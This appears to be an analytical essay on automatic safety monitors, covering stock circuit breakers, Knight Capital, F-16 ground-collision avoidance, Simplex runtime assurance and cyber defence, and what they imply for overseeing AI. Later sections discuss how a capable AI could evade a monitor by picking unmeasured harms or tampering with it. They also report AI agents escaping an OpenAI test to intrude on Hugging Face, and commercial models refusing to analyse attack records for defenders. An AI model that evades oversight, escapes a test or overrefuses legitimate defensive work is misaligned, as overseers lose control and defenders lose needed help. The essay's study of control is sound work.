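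Trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches its night-time band. The main exchange may halt trading in the stock, for instance if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the halt lasts until the overnight session ends. The SEC reasons that trading should resume when more people are likely to take part. This fits the view that a pause works by giving others time to judge, since at 2 a.m. there may be too few of them for a five-minute pause to do much good.

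At night, CME stops trading in its stock-index futures for two minutes if they move more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. These futures may be better suited to short overnight pauses because they already have an active overnight market.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current market-wide rule was first triggered in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell at least 7% on four days within a week and a half, but never as much as 13% in a day.

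| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. But a circuit breaker is meant to prevent a disorderly fall, in which buyers disappear and prices become a poor guide to what stocks are worth. It isn't meant to keep prices up when investors have good reason to sell, as they did in March 2020. How trading went after it resumed is therefore a better test than where the market closed.

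The MWCB Working Group examined this with data on quotes and auctions. Price quotes changed more from second to second on the days with halts than on other days that spring, but after the reopening auctions these fluctuations fell to about the level of the other days. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The reopening auctions were small, but together with the earlier opening auctions they handled about as many shares as ordinary openings in January. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

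These comparisons don't show what would have happened without a halt. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when trading is usually at its most volatile, so some of the calm might have come anyway. On March 16 the halt began one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 stocks had held opening auctions on their main exchanges. The group's members also run or trade on these markets, and they were judging rules they already operated.

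*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger design, difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. Using records of individual trades and quotes, it found that the halts made stocks more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the spread, the gap between the best price to buy and the best price to sell. But trading volume rose, and buyers came in especially for the stocks that had fallen hardest. The paper's overall judgement is favourable. If a pause is meant to bring buyers back, their return is the most relevant finding, and some instability while they look for a price seems tolerable.

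The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, reported a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. In its data, returns stabilised and prices became more informative after the halts. Summaries of the paper differ on trading costs. According to an abstract from the federation, they fell, but the trade publication Investment Executive reported that spreads widened, as the difference-in-differences study also found.

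The evidence for market-wide halts is moderately good, but it comes from four halts in eight trading days during one crisis. In those same days the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero and announced emergency lending, so no study of the four halts can fully separate their effects from those of the Fed's actions.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may sell before it begins because they fear being unable to sell during it. Their selling brings the halt closer, which gives others a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the effect is strong enough, a circuit breaker causes some of the halts that make it seem necessary.

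On January 4, 2016, China began using a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index fell 5% that day soon after the lunch break, and was down 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7 it hit both limits again, and the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, after about 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

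The Chinese rule set the trigger for closing the market for the day close to the trigger for a temporary halt, a feature that critics had blamed in New York in 1997. After the 15-minute halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from doing so. Traders had time to think during the halt, and many seem to have decided to sell while they still could.

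Some of the January selling would surely have happened under any rules, though. There was bad news about Chinese manufacturing on January 4 and about the falling currency on January 7. Share prices fell by about 5% again on January 11, when there was no breaker.

A theoretical model suggests that the effect should exist even if nobody panics. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with two kinds of investor, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares, which is safe as long as they can sell when the price falls. They can't sell while the breaker has the market closed, and by the time it reopens they may owe more than their shares are worth. They therefore have to pay off their loans before the closure by selling shares to the pessimists as the price approaches the trigger.

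The pessimists then set the price, even if they own little of the market. In the model, the breaker makes prices lower, more volatile and more likely to reach the trigger. The model's investors all respond sensibly to a rule that everyone knows, so better-informed or calmer traders would not remove the effect.

The evidence from real markets is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a stock could move only 7% in a day. Prices sped up as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence was weak for the lower limit. This fits poorly with the usual explanation, which is about frightened sellers. Clapham and colleagues found no magnet effect in a sample of 3,271 volatility interruptions, which are short automatic halts in single stocks. That sample is far larger than four market-wide halts, but a short halt in one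 stock also gives traders much less to fear than the closure of a whole market.

The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the US halts of March 2020, rather than rushing to trade.

The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, on weaker grounds. A committee advising the SEC had cited China in 2016 when it suggested raising the 7% trigger to 10%. The Working Group replied that on each of the four days with a halt, the index kept falling afterward and reached its low between 7% and 13%, so neither number seemed to attract it. This is weak evidence about the 7% trigger, because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt. March 11 is better evidence, because the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. But that is only one day, and on the other four days when the index fell more than 6%, it went on to fall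 7%.

The theory and the American findings may both be right, since they concern different kinds of halt. In the model, as at China's 7% trigger, the market stays closed for the rest of the day. After a 7% halt in America, traders can expect to sell again soon after 15 minutes, and the next trigger is six percentage points further down, so they have much less reason to rush to sell before the halt. The American trigger most like China's is the 20% fall, and the Working Group declined to draw any conclusion about it because the S&P 500 has never fallen that far under the present rule.

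The traders in all these cases were protecting their own money, not trying to defeat the breaker, and they planned around the published rule for when trading would stop. A monitor's designers can reduce this problem by making the stop short and its end certain, as the American exchanges did, so that the traders being watched lose little by waiting. This works only if they have no great need to act before the stop, since someone trying to finish a theft would still hurry.

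### Knight Capital: a price rule and one firm's losses

On August 1, 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail.

Knight's automatic router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new code reused the switch that turned this function on. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending small orders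 and could not detect that the large ones were already filled.

The router turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones and traded more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and it owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it had sold without owning.

A market-wide breaker could hardly have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others in similar amounts, so the effects on an index would largely have cancelled out. In 37 stocks, the price did change by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But the single-stock breakers of the time were triggered by a 10% move within five minutes, and a price can move that far over 45 minutes without setting one off. The limit up-limit down bands were not yet in operation. A pause would have stopped trading in that stock for only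 a few minutes, after which the router could have carried on. All these safeguards were based on prices, but the main harm was building up in Knight's accounts.

Knight had information about the problem. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the router and the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool gave no automatic warning and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them.

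Knight was adding an average of almost $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second. An automatic stop at the account's own limit would have triggered about a second after the error began, without having to determine what the router was doing or why.

Instead, Knight's technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This turned on the old function there as well, and the losses got worse. The technicians knew far more about the system than is built into any position limit, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute while they worked. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

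The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this. Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to check orders before sending them. Their systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset limit on credit or capital. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because they duplicate earlier ones or because of their price or size, either singly or over a short period. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

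Knight had some checks of this kind, but they were applied at the wrong point or measured the wrong thing. Several examined orders before they reached the router, when they were still correct. A price check blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. This would easily have exposed the fault, since 212 orders went in and millions came out.

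Preset limits like these catch errors well because a malfunctioning program doesn't adjust its orders to stay within them. Like the worm throttle, they would be less useful against someone who knew them and kept every order within them.

Knight had a warning about its controls ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask what would stop a system that was sending bad orders for some other reason. A firm-wide limit connected to every system that sent orders might have cut both incidents short, even if no one had foreseen either fault.

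## Automatic ground-collision avoidance: a simple system that overrides a skilled pilot

Like Knight Capital, fighter pilots long had warnings but no system that acted on them. Cockpit systems sounded an alarm when an aircraft was about to hit the ground, but a Pentagon safety council found in 2005–06 that the crash rate had not changed (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*). These crashes, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

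An alarm speeds up detection, but the pilot must still decide what to do and then do it, and may be unable to do either. Hard turns can drain enough blood from the brain to make a pilot pass out. The pilot is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Other pilots stay conscious but become disoriented, and may believe they are flying level when they are diving upside down.

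The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto-GCAS, detects an impending crash into the ground, determines when to act and carries out the avoidance maneuver itself. The US Air Force has used it in F-16s since 2014. It has no information about the mission or the enemy, yet it can take control from a highly trained pilot.

### The last second and a half

Throughout the flight, Auto-GCAS repeatedly locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts the path it would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the profile of the ground ahead. The system does nothing until the path touches that profile. Then the autopilot takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear.

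Auto-GCAS always uses the same recovery manoeuvre. A pilot in a valley might escape by turning instead, but Auto-GCAS only has to work out whether its one manoeuvre will still succeed. In effect, it keeps calculating the last moment at which the manoeuvre would work and acts just before then.

The designers worked to three rules, in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's purpose, but it comes last because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground deliberately, and they had switched off earlier warning systems that raised too many false alarms. They can switch off Auto-GCAS too, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*.

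To find out how early was too early for an automatic recovery, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. These tests measured the margin in time, whereas earlier designers had measured it as height above the ground. Pilots accepted a recovery if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still clear the ground.

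The designers therefore had a window of 1.5 seconds between a recovery early enough to annoy pilots and one too late to prevent a crash. Any errors in the map, the aircraft's position or the predicted recovery had to fit within that window, which at 600 miles an hour is about 1,300 feet of flight. Auto-GCAS can wait so long because it predicts one narrow thing very accurately, which fast hardware alone could not have achieved.

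Even a skilled pilot can make the recovery worse by interfering. In tests, a wrong override lasting 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude, according to Mark Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA and is quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The designers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw (turning the nose left or right) during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder, or disengage the system completely with a switch on the control stick.

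### Saves and false alarms

In May 2016, a trainee in an F-16 over the American Southwest passed out during a hard turn. Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* how the trainee woke to the instructor repeating "recover" over the radio and saw the ground approaching fast. Auto-GCAS had already rolled the aircraft upright, and the trainee then pulled up as well.

By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributed this count on December 2 to Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. Israel is about to install the system in its own F-16s. In 2022, the US Air Force had already credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist, so either there have been few saves since then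 or Galaor's total is out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

Whether the system saved a jet depends on what would have happened without it, and experts can disagree about that. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed counts only one. The F-22 has a cruder version of the system, which uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of a terrain map. In one disputed case, in 2016, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered without further help. In another, in 2021, it took over when the jet was 4,520 feet above the Pacific, travelling at about 800 miles an hour with its nose 42 degrees down. If the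 jet had continued in a straight line, it would have hit the water in less than six seconds.

Even a cautious count is strong evidence that Auto-GCAS works, but its failure rate is less clear. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of crashes like those in the historical record, but that figure is a design estimate, not a success rate measured in service.

The evidence on unwanted activations is also indirect. The Air Force's tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, but this is mainly evidence that the manoeuvre works once it begins. The US Navy and Marine Corps have tested for unwanted activations more directly in a similar system for older F/A-18s. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) describes 16 flights that one squadron made over desert and mountains for this purpose.

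Pilots' opinions of Auto-GCAS have also improved. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, remembers pilots objecting to a computer flying their aircraft, but pilots now ask him when their own aircraft will have the system (Cremedas, 2022, *Software Saves Lives*). Their interest suggests that the system does not often take control for no reason, though a published rate of unwanted recoveries would be better evidence.

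Lyons and colleagues warn that some pilots could fly more aggressively because they believe Auto-GCAS will always save them. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery gets closer. This helps pilots anticipate the recovery but could also help them fly nearer to the limit.

When Auto-GCAS saves a pilot, though, the pilot is usually unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. For those few seconds, the monitor is faster and has better information about the ground, so it would be misleading to say that it outperforms a more capable pilot.

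### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it operates and stepping in when it is about to become unsafe. Air Force Materiel Command's *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* has a photograph of an Auto-GCAS recovery in a flight simulator. The best-known runtime assurance design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

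Simplex has three parts. A complex controller does the work as well as it can and needs no proof of safety. A simple backup controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it. A decision rule switches to the backup while the backup can still recover the system. In an F-16 with Auto-GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller and the fixed manoeuvre is the backup.

Sha explains the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) with the example of sorting a list. A fast, complicated program sorts the list, and a slow, verified one is the backup. The fast program may only swap items, so it cannot lose any, and checking whether the result is in order takes a single pass. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list again. The user gets a correct list even if the fast program always fails, provided the slow one starts early enough to meet the deadline.

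Sha also describes the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller was new and sophisticated. The plane's secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747, which engineers already understood well.

The decision rule depends on a set of recoverable states. Let *S* be the set of states in which no harm has happened. For an aircraft, a state includes its position, speed and orientation, and *S* contains every state in which it has not hit the ground. The recoverable set *R* for a given backup controller is then

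*R* = {states in *S* from which the backup, once in control, keeps the system in *S* from then on}

This must hold for every disturbance the designers have allowed for, such as wind or sensor error. Before the complex controller gets another short turn, the decision rule checks that every state it could reach during that turn is in *R*. If any is not, the backup takes over immediately.

Each turn either ends in *R* or never begins, and if it never begins, the backup can still keep the system safe. A system that starts in *R* therefore never leaves *S*. This holds regardless of the complex controller's skill or intentions, even if it is faulty, malicious or far more intelligent than the people who designed the backup.

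The guarantee depends on the backup manoeuvre. *R* excludes states from which a skilled pilot could escape but the fixed manoeuvre would fail. A better backup enlarges *R*, so the monitor can wait longer before it takes over. From other states, no manoeuvre can prevent a crash. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* gives the example of a pilot who flies too far into a box canyon, a valley closed at the far end. The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches such a state.

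### A vehicle approaching a wall

The recoverable set is easy to calculate for a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Suppose the vehicle is a distance *x* from the wall and moving at speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it at a rate *b*. If braking begins at once, the vehicle needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. The recoverable set is therefore every combination of distance and speed for which

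*x* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*)

A real monitor needs some time δ to notice the danger and apply the brakes, including any gap between checks. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at its maximum rate *a* during that time. The monitor must then intervene while the vehicle is still at least this far from the wall:

*x* = *v*δ + ½*a*δ² + (*v* + *a*δ)²/(2*b*)

The first two terms give the distance covered during the delay, and the last gives the braking distance from the higher speed. The table uses a speed of 20 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 4 metres per second squared.

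| Road | Braking rate *b* (m/s²) | Reaction delay δ (s) | Distance needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Dry | 8 | 0.25 | 32.7 |
| Dry | 8 | 0.5 | 40.8 |
| Wet | 4 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Wet | 4 | 0.5 | 71.0 |

On the dry road, removing a half-second delay saves about 16 metres, but the vehicle still needs 25 metres to stop. The wet road adds 25 metres to the stopping distance even if the monitor reacts instantly.

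Suppose the road is wet but the monitor's model assumes it is dry. With a half-second delay, the monitor intervenes 40.8 metres from the wall, and the vehicle hits it at 15.6 metres per second. With no delay but the same wrong model, the monitor intervenes at 25 metres, and the vehicle hits the wall at 14.1 metres per second. A faster monitor helps very little here because the error is in its model of how well the vehicle can brake.

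With the right model, the monitor needs only a few measurements and one formula to prevent even a superintelligent driver from making the vehicle hit the wall. But this is true only if the driver can control nothing except the accelerator. The calculation doesn't cover a driver who could alter the speed sensor or persuade a mechanic to disconnect the brakes.

### Learned controllers

This design suits controllers trained by machine learning, which can perform well even though no one can verify them. In *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025), Cai, Mao and colleagues tested it in simulation on a four-legged robot that keeps learning while it walks. The complex controller learns by trial and error. The backup is a simpler controller that relies on a physical model and updates that model as the surroundings change. When the robot comes close to an unsafe state, the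 backup takes over, and the learning controller learns from how the backup handles the situation.

Learned controllers can come to depend on a monitor, much as pilots can trust one too much. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues found in a 2022 study that this sometimes happens when controllers are trained with runtime assurance. A controller that has always had a monitor to stop it may never learn to avoid danger, so it can be less safe than it appears if the monitor is later removed. Training that rewards results achieved with the monitor's help can produce this dependence even if the controller has no intention of exploiting the monitor.

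### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Engineers can measure the states of vehicles and aircraft. For software, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out a more general limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that check a program one step at a time and halt it if the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor uses only what has happened in the current run, without analysing the program's code to predict later steps. It also cannot replace a bad step with a better one.

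Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that some identifiable bad event never happens. More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every sequence of steps that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no further steps could make it comply.

Suppose a run breaks the rule but has no such beginning. Then at every step, the run so far could still turn into one that the rule allows. A monitor that stopped runs at any of these points would sometimes stop an allowed one, so a monitor that never makes false stops has to let the bad run continue.

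"Never send anything over the network after reading the secret file" is a safety property, because once the program sends a forbidden message, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the answer might still come after any wait. Adding a ten-second deadline would make it one, but halting a late program still wouldn't produce the answer. The theorem therefore gives a condition that is necessary for enforcement but not always sufficient.

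Secrecy is another example outside the class. Suppose a program reads a secret and then proposes a meeting at 3:07. The time reveals something about the secret only if the program would have proposed a different time had the secret been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that forbids sending any messages after reading the secret, but that rule would also block harmless messages.

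A faster monitor faces the same limit if it only watches the same run more closely. Extra speed could help if the monitor used the time for something else, such as running a second copy of the program with a different secret and comparing the messages, but the monitor would then no longer fit Schneider's definition.

Auto-GCAS doesn't fit that description either, because it flies the aircraft instead of halting it. "Never hit the ground" is a safety property, but a monitor that waited until the aircraft was about to hit the ground would act too late to be useful. Auto-GCAS has to enforce the stricter rule of never leaving the recoverable set, the states from which the aircraft can still avoid the ground. This requires a way to determine which states are in the set.

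### Where the conditions fail for AI

There is no known general method for calculating the recoverable set of an AI that works through software and people. Engineers can predict the effects of a 5-g pull because they know the aircraft's aerodynamics and the terrain is fixed. Nobody has comparable equations for how an employee will respond to a persuasive email, or for what a piece of code will do once other programs start using it. A monitor with a wrong model can intervene too late even if it reacts quickly, as in the wet-road example.

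The danger from an AI is also harder to measure. Auto-GCAS compares a predicted path with a map. Some harms an AI might do can be measured in a similar way, such as by the money leaving an account or the number of files deleted. Deception has no such measure, because the same message can be honest or deceptive depending on what the sender knows.

Recovery isn't always possible either. An aircraft that is still high enough can pull up, but shutting down an AI does not recall an email or make a stolen password secret again. Stopping an AI halfway through changing a database can even do damage. Engineers can make some software recoverable by keeping backups, delaying payments or letting the AI work on a copy, but this only helps in the parts of the system where they have set up these measures.

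The pilot's good faith matters as well, even though the Simplex guarantee does not require it. Auto-GCAS can be switched off, and it guards only against collisions with the ground. A pilot who wanted to cause damage could disengage it, fly into another aircraft or use the F-16's weapons. Similarly, a capable AI that wanted to do harm would have good reason to choose a kind of harm that its monitor does not measure, or to interfere with the monitor.

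Pandya, Bland and colleagues try to apply the idea of recoverable states to AI agents in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025). They argue that refusing to act is not always safe, and that a monitor should instead steer the agent away from situations that lead to harm. Their monitor learns to predict which actions have dangerous consequences and replaces those actions with safer ones. In simulated driving and online commerce, it kept language-model agents from outcomes such as collisions and bankruptcy while they continued their tasks.

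Those simulations share two of the F-16 case's advantages: the harm is easy to define, and the monitor can learn from many failures that hurt nobody. But a learned prediction lacks the braking formula's guarantee, because it may be wrong in situations unlike those in training. An agent trying to defeat the monitor would have reason to look for such situations.

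## Automated defence against AI-assisted hacking

People who break into computer networks study the defences and try something else when one method fails, whereas a malfunctioning trading program or a pilot who has passed out is not trying to defeat its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it has seen more of these attackers use AI agents since September 2026. Many of the defenders' monitors are fast and simple, so network security is probably the closest everyday equivalent to a weak monitor watching a capable opponent. Defenders disagree about whether their monitors need to be faster.

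### The first minutes after an alert

Most large organisations run detection software on their computers. It records events such as logins, newly started programs and network connections, and raises an alert when a rule or a trained model gives them a high enough score. People can then investigate, or the software can automatically take steps the security team chose in advance.

Security software can isolate a machine by cutting every network connection except the one to the security team, who can still examine the machine and reconnect it later. It can suspend an account, which prevents new logins. An open session may survive the suspension, so the software can also revoke it by cancelling the digital token that keeps the user logged in. A firewall can block traffic to and from an address, as the blacklists in the worm simulations did.

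| Step | Information needed | Cost if the alert was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a session | Which account | The user logs in again |
| Suspend an account | Which account | One person can't work, or a program that uses the account stops |
| Isolate a machine | Which machine | Anything from one idle employee to a hospital system offline |
| Block traffic | Which address | Legitimate users of that address lose their connection |
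| Replace stolen passwords and keys | Everything the intruder may have read | Programs fail until someone gives them the new keys |
| Rebuild a machine | Which machines the intruder altered | Hours of work, and perhaps lost evidence |
| Close the original weakness | How the intruder got in | Depends on the repair |

An automated system can revoke access, suspend accounts, isolate machines and block addresses knowing only which account, machine or address to act on. These actions are also easy to reverse. Replacing keys, rebuilding machines and fixing the weakness the intruder used require an investigation, because a single missed key or machine may let the intruder back in. An automatic response can therefore help contain the intruder while people, or more capable software, work out what happened.

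However, a quick but partial response can backfire against an opponent who adapts. Suppose an intruder controls five machines and the defence isolates the only one it has detected. The intruder then knows it has been detected, and can hide on the other four or do the damage at once. The cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in a 2020 joint advisory that acting before responders know how far an intrusion extends can tip off the intruder and destroy evidence. Isolation works best early, while the intruder still has only one machine. An intruder who knows what triggers the defence might also set it off deliberately, so that it shuts down the organisation's own services.

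### How long "early" lasts

The most detailed timings come from companies that sell security services. One of them, CrowdStrike (2026), measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another machine. For criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, reports that the average was 65% faster than in 2024, and that in one intrusion data began leaving the network within four minutes.

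Google's Mandiant investigates break-ins for paying customers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises its cases from 2025 and gives figures for how long intruders went unnoticed.

| Interval in 2025 | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First access to a second machine, average | 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| First access to hand-over to another criminal group, median | 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| First access to detection, median | 14 days | Kutscher |
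| First access to detection in espionage cases, median | 122 days | Kutscher |
| Release of a fix to first use of the flaw by attackers, mean | −7 days | Kutscher |

Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. Nearly all the delay in Mandiant's cases comes before detection, unlike in Schwartau's illustrative network, where nearly all of it came after. If a security team takes four hours to respond after a 14-day detection delay, cutting the response time to four seconds would shorten the intruder's stay by about 1%.

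Faster computers would not do much to shorten the 14-day median delay either. Detection software records events as they happen, so the delay arises mainly because the relevant event was not recorded or nobody recognised it as harmful. The median rose from 11 days the year before, and Kutscher thinks the likely reason is that intruders are getting better at evading detection. Espionage groups often target equipment that cannot run detection software.

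Both companies' samples are biased, though. If an automatic response ends an intrusion in its first minute, the victim has little reason to hire Mandiant, so the median for all intrusions is probably much shorter than 14 days. Breakout time excludes intruders who never reached a second machine.

The 22-second hand-over time applies only to intrusions in which one criminal group gains access and passes it to another. These made up 9% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2022 the hand-over took more than eight hours. It is now so quick because the first group often installs the second group's software itself. Defenders still lose the eight hours in which they could have cleaned up a minor infection before it became serious. Kutscher advises them to treat minor alerts as signs of a larger attack, which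 should raise recall but will also produce more false stops.

The figure of minus seven days means that attackers began using a flaw, on average, a week before the software's maker released a fix. Installing fixes faster cannot prevent attacks that happen before a fix exists. But the figure is a mean, and a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower it considerably, so we cannot infer from it how often attackers use a flaw before its fix is released.

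Defenders have little time to respond once a flaw is public. In August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) notes that the company now measures this interval in hours instead of days. CrowdStrike's report counts automated attacks for the first time, so its totals are hard to compare with those of earlier years.

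### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, has given an unusually full account of an intrusion by AI agents that turned out to have escaped from a test at OpenAI. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, a few days after stopping the intrusion.

The company later published a more exact timeline, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) gives its main dates. The first recorded action, outside Hugging Face, was at 02:28 UTC on July 9. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, and the company cut off their access on Monday, July 13. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they gained control of several clusters, or groups of servers, less than 13 hours after their first foothold there. They then kept their access for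 about two more days.

A language model that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion from a combination of several signals. The company then revoked and replaced the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and closed the weakness that had let the agents in. To find out which credentials and machines were involved, it had other language models analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days.

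The commercial models that Hugging Face first tried for that analysis refused to process the attack records, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This caused a delay unrelated to computing speed. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and now advises other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

The agents were probably not too fast for people to stop. Over the whole campaign they averaged one action every 22 seconds, although they worked in parallel and surely in bursts. Thirteen hours is plenty of time for a person to isolate a machine. But it was the weekend, and one of the company's first improvements was an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that part of the delay was in getting the warning to someone who could act on it. Automatic isolation might have removed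 that delay, but so might phoning a responder on Saturday.

Simple access rules blocked some of the agents' actions without recognising an attack. According to Dubach, they refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and encryption keys. The agents still obtained one item that contained 136 keys. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had copied a database in bulk or altered any software it distributed, but OpenAI believes they were looking for answers to a benchmark. Intruders who wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage in two and a half days.

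### Faster response or fewer openings

Mo Cashman, chief technology officer of the security company Trellix, wants defenders to respond much faster. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* reports a timetable he presented in November 2026. Under it, defenders should identify an attack within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours and decide what to do within four. Carrying out the decision may take 4 to 72 hours.

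Fifteen minutes would be soon enough to catch an average intruder on the first machine, but a decision after four hours would come more than three hours after the intruder had moved on, by CrowdStrike's average. Cashman's timetable therefore makes sense only if something contains the intruder at the first alert, before anyone understands the attack. Trellix has sometimes begun a partial repair within 20 minutes, but only for customers where it had already installed the necessary tools.

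Yagub Rahimov, an AI security specialist, shares Cashman's concern. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports that Rahimov thinks human-led defences may struggle to keep up with coordinated groups of AI agents, but sees no need to panic. Hugging Face also concluded that defenders need AI to keep pace. Its view deserves some weight because it was the victim and was not selling a defence.

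Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who halted the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, thinks the claim that defenders need AI to keep up with AI-assisted attacks is mostly marketing. *Machine Speed is a lie*, which Hutchins published as MalwareTech (2026), argues that attacks have been automatic for decades. The Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988, and WannaCry reached at least three million computers without anyone directing it. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". Familiar preventive defences that don't need AI stop even the fastest attacks.

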